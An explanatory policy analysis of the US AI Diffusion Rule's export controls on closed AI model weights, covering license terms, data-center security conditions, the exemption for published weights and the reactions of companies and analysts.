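OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3 and described it as the company's largest model yet. OpenAI did not publish an operation count, but training GPT-4.5 may also have taken more than 10^26 operations. If companies had been required to comply from 15 May, 4E091 would probably have covered at least one model on the first day, and xAI would have needed a license or an exception to copy Grok 3 to a server abroad.

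## Who could receive controlled weights, and on what terms?

A developer had two lawful ways to send controlled weights abroad. If the recipient qualified for License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the developer could send the weights without asking the government. Otherwise it had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license, under a policy that usually favored refusal. Where the recipient was headquartered mattered more than where the servers were, so an American company could store weights in many countries whose own companies could not have them.

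Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partner countries were eligible for the exception. The partner countries were only ten of the European Union's 27 members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland) and eight others (the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan). BIS wrote that it had picked places where the government had measures against diversion and where conditions encouraged companies to put advanced models to good use. The rule included no assessment of individual countries.

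### The license requirement

BIS required a license for every export, reexport and in-country transfer of controlled weights, whatever the destination. The strictness of this requirement depended on the license review policy, which BIS described in three inconsistent ways.

In one passage of the preamble, BIS applies a presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights to ensure it examines each one closely. That passage cites a different paragraph of the regulations from the one BIS used for weights, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. In a later passage, BIS applies a presumption of approval for partner countries and of denial for all other destinations.

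In the binding text, the test is the end user's headquarters. The presumption of denial applies to end users based outside the United States and the partner countries, and to those whose ultimate parent company is based outside them. BIS set no presumption for anyone else, which would probably have left it to decide those applications case by case. The two narrower versions give different answers for several kinds of recipient:

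| Recipient | Preamble's later passage (by destination) | Binding text (by headquarters) |
|---|---|---|
| British company in the UK | Approval | No presumption |
| UK subsidiary of an Indian company | Approval | Denial |
| Indian company in India | Denial | Denial |
| US company's own servers in the UAE | Denial | No presumption |
| US company's own servers in China | Denial | No presumption |

BIS can't have intended the result in the bottom row, and it could still have refused such an application. Eligible companies would seldom have needed to apply because they could use the exception, so the review policy mostly affected other applicants.

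Suppose a US lab had wanted to give an Indian bank a copy of its weights to run on the bank's own servers. The lab could not have used the exception, because the bank is based in India. Under *Part 748* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, which covers license applications, the lab would have had to apply itself, as the exporter, and name everyone involved. It could first have asked BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a license was likely, though a favorable answer would not have bound BIS. The lab would then have had to overcome the presumption of denial. BIS had said it would check the risk of diversion and the recipient's security, so the lab's best case would have been evidence on both. A license, if BIS granted one, would normally have lasted four years. BIS cut the usual term to one year for advanced chips but not for weights.

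Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes a scheme with three categories of country. Companies in the middle category, which included India, could buy limited quantities of chips or apply for approval as a "validated end user", a data center operator that BIS has vetted in advance. For controlled weights, however, an Indian company faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one. Even a validated data center in India could not store the weights unless an eligible company owned or operated it. The only difference for weights was that eligible companies could store their own copies in the middle countries but not in the countries of concern.

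### License Exception AIA

Suppose the same lab wants to copy its weights to its own data center near London. The copy is an export, so the lab needs a license or an exception. AIA is available if the company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, is based in the United States or a partner country, and the recipient is located outside the countries of concern. The facility storing the weights must also meet security conditions covering the building and its systems. Here the recipient is the lab itself, which is American, so it only has to meet the security conditions.

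The lab would not have had to file anything. BIS required companies buying advanced chips under AIA to sign a certification about how they would use them, and for large orders the seller had to send the certification to BIS. Neither requirement applied to weights. The lab had to keep records and have an outside assessor certify the data center's security each year. BIS could ask for the records and the security certification, but it would not automatically have learned which countries held copies of a given model.

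Under the binding text, the London site had to meet the security conditions, although the preamble makes this a little unclear. The text's general permission for exports to companies located in partner countries covers chips and their associated software and technology. Weights have their own paragraph, which includes the security conditions and makes no exemption for partner countries. In part of the preamble, however, BIS describes exports to companies located in partner countries separately from exports to eligible companies elsewhere, which could mean that the conditions covered only the latter. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, likewise describes AIA as authorizing exports to companies located in partner countries and includes 4E091 among the eligible items. The conditions did not apply to the lab's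 data center in Virginia, because keeping weights there involved no export.

The headquarters test also had a gap, because a recipient qualified if it "or" its ultimate parent was based in an eligible country. Read literally, the test allowed a company headquartered in London to receive weights under AIA even if its parent was in Mumbai or Beijing. The preamble rules this out, and BIS would surely have followed the preamble. But under the binding text, the London company apparently didn't need a license, even though it would have faced a presumption of denial if it applied for one.

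The United Arab Emirates is neither a partner country nor a country of concern, so an American lab could keep weights in Abu Dhabi under AIA, with the same security conditions as in London. The same rule separately limited the chips needed to run the model.

A lab that rented servers from an Emirati cloud company was a harder case, because the lab was eligible and the cloud company was not. If only the lab could access the files, it could reasonably argue that it was the sole recipient, because AIA set conditions for the facility but not for its owner. If the cloud company's engineers could copy the files, the lab would have needed a license. BIS was clearer about validated end users, which could store controlled weights outside the partner countries only in facilities that an eligible company owned or operated.

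AIA did not cover exports to the countries of concern, even to an American lab's own servers there. That excluded Hong Kong as well as mainland China, since US export law treats them as a single destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The security conditions

BIS wrote 19 numbered guidelines for validated end users, covering subjects such as ownership, chip transfers and reporting. It applied three of them, paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, to any facility that stored weights under AIA, whether or not the operator was a validated end user.

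Paragraph 14 covers the data center as a whole. It is based on NIST 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency, applied at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest level, meant for the most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine controls from the catalog, including attempts by testers to break into the building. The operator had to give weights and any proprietary training techniques a high sensitivity rating for secrecy, protection from alteration, and availability.

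An outside assessor had to certify all this every year. The assessor needed FedRAMP recognition and had to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. Paragraph 14 also required measures against tampering and a plan to prevent the seizure of chips. Rooms at the core of the server area could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response.

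Paragraph 15 sets requirements specific to AI systems. Operators had to follow the National Security Agency's published guidance on deploying AI securely and keep logs of how people used their systems. They had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, they had to determine the output data rate its legitimate purpose required and cap it at that rate.

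The strictest requirement applied to any interface fast enough to let someone extract the weights within six months. Such an interface could offer access only through a "narrow, well-defined API", for example one for running or fine-tuning the model, and the operator had to secure it against attempts to reconstruct the model from its answers. The speed at which this requirement began depends on the size of the file:

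speed limit = size of the weights ÷ six months

For weights that take up 810 gigabytes, like those of Llama 3.1 405B, this gives

(8.1 × 10^11 bytes) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 51,000 bytes per second

A chatbot that writes 100 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends 400 bytes per second. About 130 people using it at once would reach the limit. Any server with many customers would therefore have needed a narrow API, but commercial services generally have one already.

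The requirement would have changed more for a company's own staff. An ordinary office network can carry millions of bytes per second, so the limit would have prevented a researcher at the London site from opening the weights over it as a normal file. The company also needs a fast connection to load the complete weights, and BIS did not explain how the limit applied to that connection.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and a program for detecting insider threats. People on US sanctions lists could not enter the data center unescorted, and neither could anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern. Past work for a private company from one of those countries led to additional vetting but not automatic exclusion. Because the vetting looked at employment history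 rather than nationality, an American who had once worked for a Chinese ministry could not enter unescorted, while a Chinese citizen who had worked only in California could be cleared.

Companies did not have to comply with any of the three paragraphs until 15 January 2026. For the first eight months, an eligible company could therefore have put weights in Abu Dhabi without meeting the new security conditions, even though security was the main condition for using the exception. BIS had a practical reason for the delay, since certification at this level takes a long time and few data centers would have been ready.

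The date passed without effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced the rule, so no company had to have its facilities inspected under it.

### Weights trained in other countries

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to bring foreign-made weights under the same terms. The rule applied to weights going to any destination if they were above the compute threshold and came from a data center outside the United States whose chips or servers were subject to US export law and listed under certain entries of the control list.

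A French developer's model could fall under US law because of the chips in its Paris data center. In the same rule, BIS extended its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, which made those chips more likely to be covered. BIS did not specify whether the extension applied to chips that had reached France before the rule came out.

BIS justified the extension by arguing that the danger of the weights does not depend on where they are trained. It had also found that many foreign developers relied on chips made with US technology. A control that covered only American models would have given customers a reason to buy from foreign developers who used the same chips.

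The French developer could have kept and run its model in France without a license, since the weights would not have left the country or gone to anyone else. Sending them to Brazil would have been a reexport. The developer could have used the AIA license exception to send them to its own servers in São Paulo, because it was based in a partner country, but it would have had to meet US security standards there. Sending them to a Brazilian company would have required a US license, with a presumption of denial. The developer could have applied for that license without an American partner, because the regulations allow foreign companies to apply for reexport licenses themselves.

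A Brazilian developer with the same chips would have been worse off. It could have kept weights it trained in Brazil, but it would have needed a license to copy them to its own server in Paris, again with a presumption of denial, because the end user was based in Brazil. A Brazilian company was unlikely to reach the threshold soon, however, because of the separate limits on chips.

The foreign direct product rule also contains a drafting error. It refers to the review policy for advanced chips instead of the one for weights, which is in another paragraph. BIS must have meant the policy for weights, because it wrote in the preamble that foreign-made weights had the same review policy as American ones.

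### Foreign employees

Under the deemed-export rule, a worldwide license requirement would have applied to almost every foreign researcher at an American lab, including Canadians and Britons. BIS waived the requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or a partner country, or with an ultimate parent based there. The waiver applied regardless of nationality, so a US lab did not need a license to let one of its Chinese engineers open its weights in San Francisco.

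BIS did not explain the waiver, but probably granted it because leading labs employ many foreign researchers, including Chinese ones, and waiting for a license for each would have disrupted the labs' work. The waiver fits poorly with the government's concern about insiders, since it left the labs to decide which employees to trust.

In the preamble, BIS describes it as covering "persons employed" by eligible companies, but the binding text covers only permanent and regular employees. Elsewhere in the regulations, that term means, roughly, someone employed for at least a year or a long-term contractor who works full time for one company. A summer intern or a visiting professor would probably not have qualified. It is unclear how BIS would have reviewed a license application for the professor, because the presumption of denial depends on where the end user is headquartered, and an individual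 has no headquarters.

The waiver covered only the worldwide requirement, which BIS imposed for regional stability. An engineer from Iran, Syria or North Korea could still have needed a license under the separate anti-terrorism control. The waiver also covered only deemed exports, so if the Chinese engineer had taken a copy of the weights on a trip to Beijing, the lab would have needed a license for an actual export.

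### Cloud providers and red flag 28

A company can train a model in a data center rented from a cloud provider, which hands over the weights when training ends. This transfer is not an export if the data center and the customer are both in the United States, even if the customer is a subsidiary of a foreign company. BIS worried that the customer would then send the weights to its parent abroad.

BIS responded with a warning rather than another license requirement. It publishes a list of "red flags", signs of a possible violation that a company should look into before going ahead with a transaction. A company that ignores one risks being treated as if it knew about the violation. Red flag 28 applied to anyone providing computing services to help train a controlled model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the United States and the partner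 countries.

Suppose a US cloud provider trains such a model in Texas for the California subsidiary of an Indian firm. Under red flag 28, the provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the weights. If the customer says yes, the provider has to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one before exporting. If the customer says no, the provider may complete the job. But if the subsidiary later sends the weights to India without a license, BIS could accuse the provider of aiding and abetting the violation. BIS also encouraged providers to take their own steps to find out where the weights would go.

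Like AIA, the waiver for foreign employees applied if either the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an eligible country. A subsidiary with its headquarters in California and its ultimate parent in India could apparently have let an Indian engineer on a temporary visa work with the weights. If its headquarters had also been in India, it would have needed a license to show the engineer the weights.

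The cloud provider might also have been a validated end user, a status that made it easier to get chips for data centers abroad. Paragraph 7 of the guidelines prohibited validated end users from renting out computing power to train controlled models for companies based outside the eligible countries without BIS authorization. Unlike red flag 28, that paragraph does not mention the customer's parent. The provider may therefore have been free to rent computing power to a subsidiary with its own headquarters in California, even though it needed authorization to rent to the parent in India.

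### Access through an API

The Indian bank that could not receive the weights could still have used the model through an API, because BIS did not restrict API access. An API user receives the model's answers but not its weights, whether the server is in Virginia or is the lab's own server in Abu Dhabi.

BIS confirmed this for data centers abroad in its guidelines for validated end users. These end users could offer API access to models and rent out computing power to run them, and BIS would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. The assurance mattered to cloud providers because stricter rules for foreign sites would have pushed customers back to American ones. Validated end users could also fine-tune a controlled model within limits, so the bank could have had a version adapted to its own work, as long as the altered weights stayed with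 the provider.

A customer with API access could download as many of a model's answers as the provider allowed, because answers are not weights. But if the customer trained its own model on those answers, the rules on counting operations might have made the new model subject to the control.

Suppose a startup in Bangalore trains a closed model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. A fifth of those operations use unpublished answers bought through an API from a closed American model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Because that share is above 10 percent, the startup would have to add the American model's training operations to its own, which would put its model over the threshold. If it trained the model on chips subject to US law, the foreign direct product rule would also apply. The startup could keep using the model, but it would need a US license, with a presumption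 of denial, to give the weights to another company in Bangalore. BIS did not discuss this combination. The startup might not even be able to calculate the total, since it would need the American developer's operation count.

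## Why were published weights exempt, and what followed from that?

Published model weights were already outside the export regulations, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not need a special provision to exempt open-weight models from 4E091. BIS called the exemption "consistent with its general practice". It could have departed from that practice and controlled published weights, but it decided against doing so and explained why in the preamble.

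At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption removed no known model from the control. BIS also judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better private methods. It concluded that the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks "for now".

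Most of the benefits BIS listed depend on how many people can use a published model. Small research groups can study its safety or work on defenses against cyberattacks, and governments can test it for dangers. Small companies can build products that the leading labs lack the expertise to make, and BIS gave the example of translation apps. Closed weights offer few of these benefits, because only the developer, partners it has agreements with and anyone who steals the weights can use them. BIS therefore expected that requiring a license for closed weights would deprive the public of little.

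All of these reasons concerned the models of January 2025, but the exemption applied to any published model, however large or capable. BIS wrote that it was not controlling open weights "today" and would keep watching the risks. To stop a dangerous open release, BIS would have had to notice it coming and amend the regulations before the weights were published.

### The NTIA report

The plan to watch and wait came from another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Under Executive Order 14110, the department had to consult the public and report on models with widely available weights. NTIA received 332 comments, and BIS later cited the resulting report in its rule.

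NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) focuses on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models and other technologies already pose. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It reasoned that a ban would cut off the research needed to judge whether it was justified, while a hands-off policy would leave the government unprepared for harms it could not undo. To show how hard it is to recall a model, NTIA described how the French company Mistral AI released one through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

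NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included banning a model's distribution altogether or, less severely, stopping developers from publishing the weights while letting the public use the model on a company's servers. 4E091 similarly did not restrict access through an API.

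The plan depended on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Officials could study closed models to learn what open ones would soon be able to do, and prepare for it. NTIA thought restrictions would work best if imposed before the first open release with a given ability. But it wrote that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

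In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised against restricting open weights for "currently available systems". BIS's exemption was broader because it also covered every future open-weight model until BIS changed the regulations.

### Publishing and selling

An American lab that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations would need a license to send the weights to a bank in India, and BIS would presume denial. But the lab would need no license to post the same weights on a public website, where the bank, the Chinese military, or the terrorist organization in BIS's example could download them.

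Observers noticed this exemption early but judged it differently. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, reported without criticism that the restrictions did not affect open-weight models. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the exemption as a contradiction that BIS knowingly accepted. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, mentioned reports that China had used Meta's Llama for military purposes.

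Few companies would have published a model just to avoid needing an export license. A lab that sells access to its best model would lose most of that business if anyone could download the weights. It would have had more reason to publish an older model that earned little but still needed an export license and secure storage abroad. The lab would also have had to allow redistribution, because export law treats technology as published only if people are free to pass it on. NTIA noted that some open-weight licenses restrict redistribution.

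The bigger problem is that BIS justified a worldwide license requirement by arguing that even one diversion of an advanced model's weights could cause extreme harm, and publication makes diversion certain. BIS could still favor exempting open weights because the open models it had in mind were weaker than the closed ones it was controlling. For a published model above the threshold, it would have had to argue either that the benefits outweighed an extreme risk or that the risk was smaller than it had claimed. No such model was known to exist in January 2025, so BIS did not have to make either argument.

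### The case against controlling published weights

Defenders of the exemption can reply that a control on published weights would have failed or done too much harm. A license requirement can prevent only the first publication. DigiTimes listed the difficulty of monitoring freely available models among the reasons for the exemption, although BIS did not mention this difficulty when discussing open weights.

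A US control on published weights would also have been hard to enforce abroad. BIS could have used its foreign direct product rule to claim authority over Chinese models trained on chips subject to US law. But a Chinese developer that ignored the rule would have been beyond the reach of US courts unless it had assets or staff in the United States. In practice the control would mostly have bound American companies. That might have been enough in January 2025, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one of the largest open-weight models.

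Requiring a license to publish weights would have had serious drawbacks because a developer cannot publish them to some countries and not others. BIS could license a transfer to a German company and refuse one to a Chinese company, but a license to publish would cover both. Under the policy it had set for 4E091, BIS would presumably have refused to license publication, so the requirement would have amounted to a ban on publishing any model above the threshold. Such a ban would also have raised questions under free-speech law.

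The technology industry made the case for openness in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July whose signatories include Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

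Some signatories had a commercial interest, since companies that run open models need chips and cloud servers. The letter is also more persuasive against a general ban than against one with a high threshold. If BIS had controlled published weights for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, researchers and small companies could still have used every open-weight model that existed in January 2025. They would have lost only future models, whose benefits and dangers nobody could yet measure.

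### Open-weight models after January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. Like OpenAI's closed model o1, R1 solved problems by working through long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

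6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, about 3 percent of the compute threshold. Turning that model into R1 took further training, but far too little to bring the total near 10^26. R1 was therefore consistent with BIS's statement that no open-weight model had crossed the line.

R1 cast more doubt on BIS's judgment that open models were less powerful. That judgment was still correct, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3. But BIS had cited computing power and private methods as reasons for the closed developers' lead. DeepSeek had nearly caught up with far less computing power than BIS associated with dangerous models, and it published a description of its training method.

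Epoch AI has since made several estimates of the gap. Two of them use its capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks:

| Date of estimate | What Epoch AI compared | How far open models trailed closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly puzzles | About 7 months |
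| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The two general estimates are too close to show a clear trend, and the later two measure narrower skills. In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis similarly put China about six months behind the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). BIS was therefore right that closed models were ahead, and they stayed ahead, but only by months.

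That gap was shorter than the one BIS had planned for elsewhere in the rule. BIS set chip limits for approved data center operators in middle-category countries so that their computing clusters would stay about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. But anyone in those countries could download a model only three to seven months behind the best.

It also left little time to act within NTIA's runway, the period before open-weight models catch up with a closed one. BIS had studied AI controls for about a year before issuing the rule and then gave companies four months to comply. At that pace, an open-weight model would have matched a newly discovered ability long before a restriction took effect. BIS could have acted faster by issuing an interim final rule with no compliance delay, but only if officials had recognized the danger soon after the closed model appeared.

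By late 2026 the large open-weight models included DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, all from Chinese developers. Moonshot introduced K3 on 17 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and on some tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

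K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but that does not mean Moonshot used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 uses only about 3.2 percent of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share, or about 90 billion, the number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold would be

10^26 ÷ (6 × 9 × 10^10) ≈ 1.9 × 10^14

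or about 190 trillion, roughly 12 times as many as Moonshot used for K2. On that assumption K3 probably fell below the line, although heavy reinforcement learning could have added a lot to the total. BIS's first premise may therefore have stayed true long after it had stopped saying much about what open models could do.

Chip controls may have encouraged these releases, which 4E091 would not have restricted. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after introducing K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company with few chips reach customers through other companies' hardware, though he did not think this fully explained why Chinese developers favored open weights.

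Chinese open-weight models have also attracted many more users. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different companies' models, the Chinese models' share rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. That figure reflects price and popularity among OpenRouter's customers more than the models' capability, but it supports BIS's claim that many people benefit from published weights.

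Evidence of danger has also grown since January 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone could already download. The model was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Cyberattacks were among the harms BIS had named when it justified controlling closed weights. The experiment does not settle whether the benefits of open weights still outweigh the risks, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but it is the kind of evidence that NTIA wanted officials to collect.

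### What the exclusion for weaker closed models would have released

BIS described the exclusion for weaker closed models in two ways that would have had very different results by late 2026. The preamble compares models by what they can do, while Note 2 compares them by the number of operations used to train them.

Take Moonshot's benchmark results at face value, and assume that each closed model below took at least 10^26 operations to train. Once K3's weights were public, their status would have been:

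| Closed model | Compared with Kimi K3 | Under the preamble | Under Note 2, if matching K3 takes fewer than 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Generally weaker | Exempt | Controlled |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Generally weaker | Exempt | Controlled |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stronger on some tests | Disputed | Controlled |
| Claude Fable 5 | Stronger | Controlled | Controlled |

Under the preamble, 4E091 would have controlled a closed model only until an open model caught up. With open models four to seven months behind, a developer in November 2026 could have freely exported most closed models that were at the frontier before about April to July of that year. A temporary restriction fits BIS's stated aim of gaining time to study new models, though it would have gained only a few months for each generation.

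Note 2 would probably not have released any weights from control, because it applies only if matching the best open model takes more than 10^26 operations, and K3 probably did not need that many. OpenAI would have needed a license to give GPT-5.5 to the Indian bank, even though the bank could download a model that did better on most of Moonshot's tests. The license requirement would have hurt an American company without keeping the more capable model from anyone.

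Distillation could change that result. Under the rules on counting operations, an open model that learned heavily from a closed one could have an official count above 10^26 even if its own training used little compute. But Note 2 specifies the most efficient published method, so BIS would also have had to consider whether a developer could match the open model with less compute and without distillation. BIS did not explain how to make that comparison.

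The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the thresholds would rise automatically as open models improved. *The open weight paradox* describes the same process as a ratchet that exempts more closed models with each open release. Both descriptions fit the preamble, but under Note 2 a model like K3 would probably not have moved the threshold. The ratchet is also a weak objection to excluding weaker closed models from the control, because a closed model weaker than a published one needs little protection. The critics are really objecting to letting developers publish the stronger model.

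### Open weights in the policy debate of 2026

The Trump administration did not enforce 4E091, but it also treated open and closed models differently. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026) criticized the order as damaging to American AI exports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone because screening users was too difficult, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

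The order went further than 4E091, which had not restricted access through apps and APIs, but it had the same weakness. The government could cut off access to a closed model within days, but it could not do the same with an open model that people had already downloaded. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, especially if their weights were open.

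In August the White House showed companies a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It covers only closed models and expressly does not restrict open ones after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that this leaves out the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That could give the government an early look at American open models, in line with NTIA's advice to act before release. Chinese developers would have little reason to take part. The framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which does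 not matter to China, a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations subject to special license requirements, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese labs that release open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that restricting these models would fail because people elsewhere would keep choosing the best ones available. It compares this to US tariffs on electric cars, which kept Chinese cars out of the American market while Chinese makers gained ground abroad.

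## How did companies, governments and analysts react?

Most of the public argument over the AI Diffusion Rule was about chips. Carvao (2025) wrote in an opinion piece of 6 May that the rule had drawn mixed reviews and heavy criticism, "especially from the hardware industry". According to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, most critics objected to the rule's treatment of countries that were neither partners nor countries of concern. The leading companies either ignored model weights or gave them a sentence or two.

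### The limits on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three groups, which critics called tiers. Companies based and located in the partner countries (Tier 1) could buy chips under a license exception. BIS kept its existing near-ban for the countries of concern (Tier 3). For everyone else (Tier 2), it limited chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly a chip's maximum speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A data center operator could get more chips by becoming a validated end user. According to Morrison Foerster, a validated operator based in the United States or a partner country could build almost anywhere, but could place at most a quarter of its AI computing power in Tier 2 and about 7 percent in any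 one Tier 2 country. Validated operators based elsewhere got a growing allowance for each country.

ArentFox Schiff listed the Tier 2 limits in TPP. Dividing by 15,800 converts them to H100s:

| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary license holders in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
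| One validated Tier 2 company in one country, by the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

### Chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" and said it would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs. It objected to government control over the sale of chips, computers "and even software", but did not mention model weights. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home and had lobbied against the rule alongside Microsoft and Oracle.

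Trade associations first complained about the process. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, asked the Commerce Department in early January not to issue the rule, warning of arbitrary limits on sales of computing systems. On 13 January it joined five other groups in the National Foreign Trade Council's *Association Letter on Export Controls to POTUS* (2025), which objected to rushing out such rules without consulting industry. The technology lobby group TechNet's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which was also about chips and computing systems, asked the new administration for a review.

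Before publishing the rule, BIS doubled the time companies had to comply, from 60 days in a leaked draft to 120. Oracle's Ken Glueck (2025) had attacked that draft in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. But BIS set the comment deadline for 15 May, the day companies had to start complying, so it could not have considered last-minute comments before then. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed a month early for that reason.

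The association's comment covered only chips. It pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same national limit, and that a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. It also complained that BIS had put more than twenty NATO allies in Tier 2. The correct number is 19, but the complaint is still valid because BIS did not explain why Poland or Czechia posed a higher risk than Spain. The association wanted BIS to use its existing country groups instead.

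It also asked BIS to define "headquartered" and to give companies a way to confirm where their headquarters were for export purposes. This would have mattered for weights too, because under 4E091 a company's eligibility to receive controlled weights depended on where it was headquartered.

Oracle's objection to the data center limits rested on some arithmetic. In February Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, divided the 25 percent limit for Tier 2 as a whole by the 7 percent limit for one country:

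25 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.6

An operator could therefore use up its Tier 2 allowance in four countries, and Glueck concluded that most countries would get no chips from such operators. That doesn't follow, because 7 percent was a ceiling and an operator could have spread its chips across more countries. Countries could also get chips through ordinary licenses and locally based validated companies. Glueck argued more convincingly that the limits bore little relation to risk. For example, an operator that installed more chips for video games in the United States would have been allowed to send more chips abroad.

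Glueck accepted that the government should control chips used to develop frontier models or weapons of mass destruction, but thought it could do so by watching a few very large sites. He argued that data centers big enough to train frontier models use so much power that nobody could secretly divert that many chips from an American cloud company. This argument does not apply to model weights, which a thief can copy without moving any chips.

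The most common prediction was that customers who were denied American chips would buy Chinese ones. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) called the rule a gift to China's AI sector and compared the risk to China's earlier success in selling 5G equipment. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave the best reply. By its figures, Huawei's newest AI chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's latest system, and only about a fifth of Huawei's previous chips were free of manufacturing defects. If China could not make enough good chips for its own developers, it could not quickly supply the rest of the world. This argument depends on China's factories staying behind, so it is weaker over a longer period.

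Microsoft asked the government to drop the numerical limits for Tier 2 but keep the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on how customers could use AI. Microsoft did not mention model weights, but BIS had taken its storage conditions for controlled weights from those security standards. Oracle disliked the standards almost as much as the limits.

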